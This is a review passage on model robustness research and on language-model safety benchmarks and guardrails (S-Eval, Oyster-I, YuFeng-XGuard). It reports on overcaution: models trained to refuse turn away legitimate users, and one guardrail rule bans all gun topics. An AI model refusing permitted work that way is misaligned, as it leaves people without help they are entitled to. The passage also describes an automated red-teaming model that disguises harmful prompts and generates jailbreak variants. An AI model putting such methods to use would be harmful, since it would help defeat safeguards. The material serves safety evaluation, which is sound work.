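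The other test set is for object detectors, which have to find every object in a picture and draw a box round it. For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 6,782 unusual pictures from the internet, showing the 80 kinds of object in COCO, the standard collection for this task. The pictures are of six types: bad weather, paintings, handmade models, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which depends on correct labels and accurate boxes and has a maximum of 100.

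Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O. It did best in bad weather (25.1) and worst on sketches (9.8) and tattoos (10.1). Detectors with better COCO scores tend to do better on COCO-O too, so the authors also calculated

effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

where 0.45 is the slope they found for 11 older detectors. A positive score means that a detector copes with strange pictures better than its ordinary performance would predict.

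After testing more than 100 detectors, Mao and colleagues concluded that the backbone, which extracts features from the image, matters most for robustness. Giving Faster R-CNN a newer backbone raised its COCO-O score to 24.9 and its effective robustness from −0.41 to +4.33. DETR, which uses a transformer to find objects, did badly, with an effective robustness of −1.82. Very large models trained on extra data did best, though the authors caution that the models' training data may have included cartoons and sketches.

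They also report that an adversarially trained detector generalised poorly, scoring 13.7 on COCO-O against 18.7 for the standard version. By their own formula, though, its effective robustness hardly changed (−0.28, compared with −0.18), because its score on ordinary pictures had also fallen, from 42.0 to 31.0. The detector had become worse in general, not especially weak on unfamiliar pictures.

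### The study of 55 models

In a study published in a journal in 2025, Liu and colleagues evaluated image models' robustness to both attacks and natural changes. Tsinghua researchers led the work, and Chen is seventh of the ten authors. They tested 55 ImageNet models on ten sets of images and against eight attacks.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than older convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to each study testing at a different ε, the limit on how much an attack can change an image. They instead searched for the smallest change that fooled the model on each image and plotted accuracy against the size of the change.

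With adversarial training, transformers performed best. The most robust was Swin, which stayed above 60% accuracy at ε = 4/255. This seems to conflict with the RVT tests, where limiting attention to local windows, as Swin does, slightly reduced the robustness of DeiT-Ti, a smaller network. Swin also processes the image at several resolutions, which may more than make up for that effect.

For natural changes, the type of network mattered less than its design details and training. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses several ideas from transformers, did as well as the best transformer. Training the biggest version first on a larger collection of 14 million images raised its average over the ten sets from 51.0 to 57.4.

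Liu and colleagues also conclude that, for a given design, there is a trade-off between resistance to attacks and resistance to natural changes. Their results support this for most networks, but the effect depends on the kind of natural change. Adversarial training cut ResNet-50's accuracy on objects in odd positions and settings from 17.9% to 9.1%, but raised it on art and cartoons from 35.4% to 40.3%. They found that adversarially trained models rely more on shape, which probably helps with drawings. For the transformer ViT-B, adversarial training raised the average over all ten sets from 35.8 to 39.1.

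### EasyRobust

*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a public toolkit that brings together much of this work and can be used to train, test and examine robust image models. Its six components are attacks, image augmentations, optimisers, network layers, benchmarks and ready-made models. It provides 27 training methods and network designs, including RVT and DAT, and more than 20 trained models. Users can test a model with AutoAttack and seven sets of unfamiliar images. Other tools show which parts of an image the model relied on and how close the image is to the point where the model's answer would change.

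The trained models may be the most useful part, since others can use them without doing adversarial training themselves. A Swin-B in the collection correctly labels 75.05% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 47.42% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. For an adversarially trained ResNet-101, the figures are 69.51% and 41.04%.

The toolkit predates its paper, since the 2022 paper on DAT already listed the EasyRobust repository as the location of its code. ImageNet-E and COCO-O also use the repository. In March 2025, Mao and colleagues promised further methods and tests, but the 27 methods they list seem to date from 2022 or earlier. Development had probably slowed well before the paper came out, as Chen and several colleagues turned to language models.

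## Safety tests and guardrails for language models, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot's reply to a dangerous question, unlike a test picture, has no label that a computer can check. Testers have to decide which topics are dangerous, write questions about them and judge whether each reply could do harm. Chen and colleagues had faced a similar problem in their 2021 contest, which set no limit on how much pixels could be changed, and they used human judges for its final. To test language models, the team used other language models for most of the work.

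### S-Eval

Researchers at Alibaba and Zhejiang University built S-Eval, an automated test of whether language models give harmful answers (Yuan et al., 2024, *S-EVAL*). Chen is the fourth of twelve authors on the version of the paper published in 2025 at ISSTA, a conference on software testing.

The authors began with a taxonomy of risks, drawing on government policies, companies' content rules, and research in sociology and criminology. It has 8 dimensions, including crime, hate speech, data privacy, extremism and bad advice on money, medicine or law. These divide into 102 risks over as many as four levels. Tax evasion, for example, falls under economic crimes, within the dimension of crimes and illegal activities.

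The team then needed prompts about every risk, which ordinary chatbots are bad at writing. When the team asked GPT-4 for prompts about crime, it refused 80% of the requests, and only 12.3% produced a usable prompt. Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat did not refuse, but only 19% of requests produced a usable prompt. Training Qwen further on examples from experienced content reviewers and other sources raised this to 82.8%.

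The resulting testing model can write prompts from a definition of a risk or from facts collected online, or rewrite an older prompt to hide its harmful aim. It also turns each prompt into ten attack versions using known types of jailbreak, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers that its safety training should prevent.

The next step removes weak prompts. The program compares prompts about the same risk using

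similarity = 0.2 × closeness in meaning + 0.8 × closeness in spelling

and treats any pair scoring above 0.55 as duplicates. To find prompts that are too harmless, it has several language models answer each one. A separate critique model rates the safety of every answer from 0 to 1, and a prompt stays only if its average is below 0.95.

The same critique model evaluates the answers in the final tests. It is another version of Qwen-14B-Chat, trained on 100,000 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 labelled and specialists reviewed. For each answer, it gives a verdict, a score and a short explanation. In one example, a chatbot lists ways to threaten people economically, such as dismissal. The critique model scores the answer 0.072 and explains that unscrupulous people could use the list.

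The full S-Eval collection has 20,000 base prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, and 200,000 attack prompts. The researchers tested 21 models on a tenth of it to save computing power. They report that an "industrial partner", presumably Alibaba, already uses S-Eval on models that serve millions of people.

### How far to trust the scores

The same group created the taxonomy, the prompts and the judge. If the group overlooked a kind of harm, the prompts don't cover it, and if its definition of harm is unusual, models whose answers fit that definition score better. The judge also helps to choose the prompts, so if it fails to recognise the harmful answers to a prompt, that prompt is likely to be removed before the test begins.

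The main test of the critique model compared it and three other automatic judges with human labels on 2,000 answers from Qwen-7B-Chat. Each judge was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe answers caught and the share of safe answers passed. The critique model scored 92.23% in Chinese and 88.23% in English, while LLaMA-Guard-2, Meta's model for the same job, scored 76.23% and 69.32%. LLaMA-Guard-2 raised few false alarms but caught only 41% of the unsafe English answers, compared with 84% for the critique model.

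The comparison favours the critique model because it had learned this team's standards, while LLaMA-Guard-2 applied its own default policy. The answers also all came from a single model in the same family as the judge.

A second check is more reassuring. The two judges' safety scores for 12 chatbots tested in English had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match, so another company's judge would rank the chatbots in much the same order. But both judges marked answers to the same prompts, so their agreement doesn't show whether the taxonomy has gaps.

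Yuan and colleagues also treat low scores as a sign of a good test, and say that every model scored lower on S-Eval than on four older benchmarks. But in their results, LLaMA-2-13B scored slightly higher on S-Eval in English (85.1%) than on one of those benchmarks, Flames (84.6%). The low scores are also partly a product of selection, because they had already removed prompts that models tended to answer safely. The wide spread of scores on S-Eval is better evidence that it is a good test. On AdvBench, one of the older benchmarks, most models scored about 95% or more, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

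Outside reviewers have mostly accepted the published claims about S-Eval without testing them. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) recommend it for continuous monitoring and compliance checks because of its scale and adaptability, but their literature review includes no new test of it. S-Eval's published scores come from one AI judge, and elsewhere in the review Srivastava and colleagues warn against relying on a single judge. They cite work in which changes in the style of an answer raised a safety judge's rate of missed harm by up to 24 percentage points, and they recommend using several judges along with human checks.

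### Language, size and jailbreaks

The 21 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have long since replaced them. The patterns in the results may apply to newer models better than the scores do.

Safety often varied sharply by language. Baichuan2-13B answered 77.4% of the base prompts safely in English but only 33.9% in Korean. GPT-4-Turbo's rate fell from 60.0% in English to 46.4% in Swahili. The researchers conclude that models are less safe in languages with less training data, but not all the results fit this pattern. The two GPT models they tested in six languages did worse on average in French (51.5%) than in Bengali (53.0%). The researchers used machine translation for the prompts and the answers, which may have added errors.

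They report that safety rises as models in a family get bigger, then levels off or falls at the largest. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because only one of three families shows this clearly. In English, LLaMA-2 fell from 85.1% at 13 billion parameters to 77.2% at 70 billion, a drop too large to be chance. Qwen's drop from 73.5% to 71.5% could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts. In Chinese, Qwen's largest model was its safest, at 73.1%, compared with 66.5% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

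On average, a single attack prompt produced an unsafe answer 48% of the time in Chinese and 44% in English. At least one of a prompt's ten attack versions worked 98.6% of the time in Chinese and 95.6% in English.

Errors by the critique model inflate this second pair of figures. The check against human labels implies that it misclassifies about 8% of safe English answers as unsafe. If such errors were independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still seem to fail at least one of ten attacks on about 55% of prompts. The models were certainly easy to break, but a figure near 100% is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

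Chen also co-authored research on attacks in this period. dblp lists a 2024 paper on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation and the 2025 paper on poisoned retrieval.

### Oyster-I and the case against refusal

A model that refuses everything gets full marks on S-Eval. ChatGLM3-6B had the best safety score in Korean because its answers were often irrelevant or repetitive. In September 2025, thirty authors led by Ranjie Duan, with Chen listed thirteenth, argued that safety should mean more than withholding harmful answers.

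Developers commonly train models for safety on risky questions paired with refusals. *Oyster-I* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained this way learn to react to words such as "hack" or "drug", so they turn away people with good reasons to ask, yet a rephrased attack can still get through. Duan, Liu and colleagues are most concerned about users in distress or under a false belief, such as a worried parent who asks about an unproven remedy for a child. A flat refusal leaves the parent no better informed and may send them to a less careful source. A better answer would acknowledge the worry, suggest safe alternatives and point to trustworthy help.

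This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The psychological studies that the paper cites for the effect of refusals date from 1999 to 2012, so they could not have included people refused by a modern chatbot. The alternative is also not entirely new. The paper acknowledges that earlier training methods, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, already add explanations or lawful alternatives to refusals.

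They call their approach constructive safety alignment. It treats a conversation as a leader-follower game, in which the model moves first and chooses its answer with the user's likely reaction in mind. It rates a request by type of risk, severity and apparent intent, and then looks for what the authors call the "pearl point". In outline, the problem is to

choose the reasoning steps that maximise helpfulness, subject to the answer staying safe.

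The model works out in writing what the user needs, what could go wrong, which guidelines apply and how to respond. A procedure called linguistic backpropagation uses feedback on these steps to revise them repeatedly until they lead closer to the target. The name comes from the standard method for training neural networks, which passes an error backwards to correct each layer.

The team trained a model, Oyster-I, with this method and compared it with others on a new benchmark of people in difficult situations. Oyster-I scored 0.5627 for constructive answers, below GPT-5's 0.6075 but above the other open models. On the most dangerous requests, Oyster-I was safe 93.94% of the time, compared with 79.00% for GPT-5. On the team's own set of jailbreaks, it scored 92.54 for safety, close to OpenAI's o1 at 95.84. As with S-Eval, the group that designed the method also wrote the main tests.

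The obvious objection is that a more helpful answer has more room to reveal something harmful. GPT-5 was the more constructive model but the less safe one on dangerous requests, which fits this objection. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a different system that also reasons about risk before answering. Removing that system's explicit risk steps raised helpfulness by 10.0% and lowered the safety score by 3.3%. This supports the objection, but also Duan, Liu and colleagues' decision to make the model reason about risk.

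Intent is the harder problem because a model has only the user's messages to judge it by. One of *Oyster-I*'s examples of a wrongly refused user is a scientist who wants to analyse a drug's components. However, S-Eval's testing model learned to disguise questions about making drugs as academic chemistry. A rating of intent cannot distinguish an honest chemist from a liar who sends the same message. The model's best protection is an answer that would be safe to give to either, though in some cases it will be little more useful than a refusal.

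### YuFeng-XGuard

A company that doesn't want to leave this judgement to the chatbot alone can add a guardrail model, a separate model that checks prompts or answers for risk before they pass through the system. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one in two sizes, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Chen is seventh of the fifteen authors and one of nine listed as core contributors. The paper was his latest on dblp as of early 2026.

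The guardrail model uses S-Eval's taxonomy, which Lin and colleagues describe as having 9 dimensions and 28 categories. The original taxonomy had 8 dimensions, 25 second-level categories and 102 risks. The guardrail adds a ninth dimension with three categories of risk involving minors.

Each category has a short code, and there is another for safe text. The first token (the first unit of text) that the model produces is one of these codes. The probability it gives to that code serves as its confidence, s, and the operator sets a threshold, τ, for each category c. The system blocks the text if

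s_c ≥ τ_c.

The tests used a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for answers. The system can stop after the first token, which keeps it fast, or continue and write an explanation for a human reviewer.

The model gives its verdict before its explanation, so it cannot have used the explanation to reach the verdict, although Lin and colleagues say that the explanation exposes the model's reasoning. In one of their examples, a platform has banned suggestive passages that use more than three adjectives for parts of the body. The model flags a sentence for describing a collarbone with "four adjectives", then lists five, three of which describe the woman's fingers. The verdict is defensible under the rule, but the explanation is wrong. Reviewers should read these explanations as arguments for a verdict, which may still help them spot a bad verdict.

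The authors also tried having the model explain before giving its verdict. Without extra training, this made it slightly less accurate on most tests. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts fixed the problem, raising the score on prompts in many languages from 74.19 to 79.34. They left the reinforcement learning out of the released model because explaining first is slower and the training did little for immediate verdicts.

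### Changing the policy

Most guardrails are trained on a fixed definition of what to block, so adding a rule requires retraining. The 8-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard can instead take extra rules as input along with the text. For example, an online shop that wants to stop sales of restricted goods could add a category with the code "a" and a definition that includes weapons, medicines, and wildlife and hunting tools. When a seller then asks for three marketing points for a mousetrap, stressing that it also catches weasels, the model returns "a" with a confidence of 0.67 and explains that the trap is for wild animals. The shop would block the request at a threshold of 0.5 but allow it at 0.7.

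To teach this skill, the researchers had another model write new rules for existing texts. Some rules reversed the original verdict, so the guardrail had to apply the rule it was given instead of relying on how dangerous the text looked.

YuFeng-XGuard applied new categories well. On a test with added shopping rules, its F1 score was 0.91. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, which also takes rules as input, scored 0.77. Both models scored lower when the rules changed the scope of an existing category. YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.75, and about one in three of its flags was wrong. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard scored 0.67, the same as a program that flagged every text would score if half of them broke the rules.

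This flexibility lets the operator set rules that are cruder than the default. One of the paper's sample rules bans any topic related to guns, even if the chatbot refuses to answer. Duan, Liu and colleagues had criticised this sort of blocking by subject four months earlier.

### Results and limitations

The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. Qwen3Guard, a rival, is also from Alibaba. SEval2.0 is a newer version of S-Eval that tests whether a guardrail lets safe, constructive answers through.

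| Test | 8B | 0.6B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, ten sets | 82.8 | 82.5 | 79.4 (PolyGuard-7B) |
| Answers, seven sets | 85.7 | 84.8 | 83.6 (Qwen3Guard-8B, strict) |
| Prompts in many languages | 83.9 | 80.8 | 85.7 (Qwen3Guard-8B, strict) |
| Jailbreak prompts | 97.6 | 97.2 | 94.2 (PolyGuard-7B) |
| SEval2.0 prompts | 93.7 | 90.9 | 83.6 (GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B) |
| SEval2.0 answers | 80.8 | 78.1 | 75.5 (GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B) |

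The small model performs well for its size. It was trained on the larger model's outputs and scores within a point of that model in the first two rows, though it was not trained on changed policies.

YuFeng-XGuard's lead over rivals owes a lot to S-Eval, which supplied the taxonomy, a key part of the training data and some of the tests. Without the S-Eval test set, the 8B model's average on answers falls to 84.9, below the 85.9 of Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode. On prompts, it stays ahead of PolyGuard without S-Eval, but only because of a benchmark on wrongly refused questions, where it scored 41.9 and PolyGuard 10.3. On the other eight sets, PolyGuard averages 87.2 and YuFeng-XGuard 86.7. YuFeng-XGuard's main advantage is probably that it blocks fewer harmless questions, which matters a great deal on a platform where most users mean no harm.

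Lin and colleagues warn that new kinds of attack may get past the model and that it may have picked up biases from its training data or from the AI models that labelled that data. They add that the default categories may not suit every country's laws and culture, and that the model may misinterpret vague or conflicting rules.
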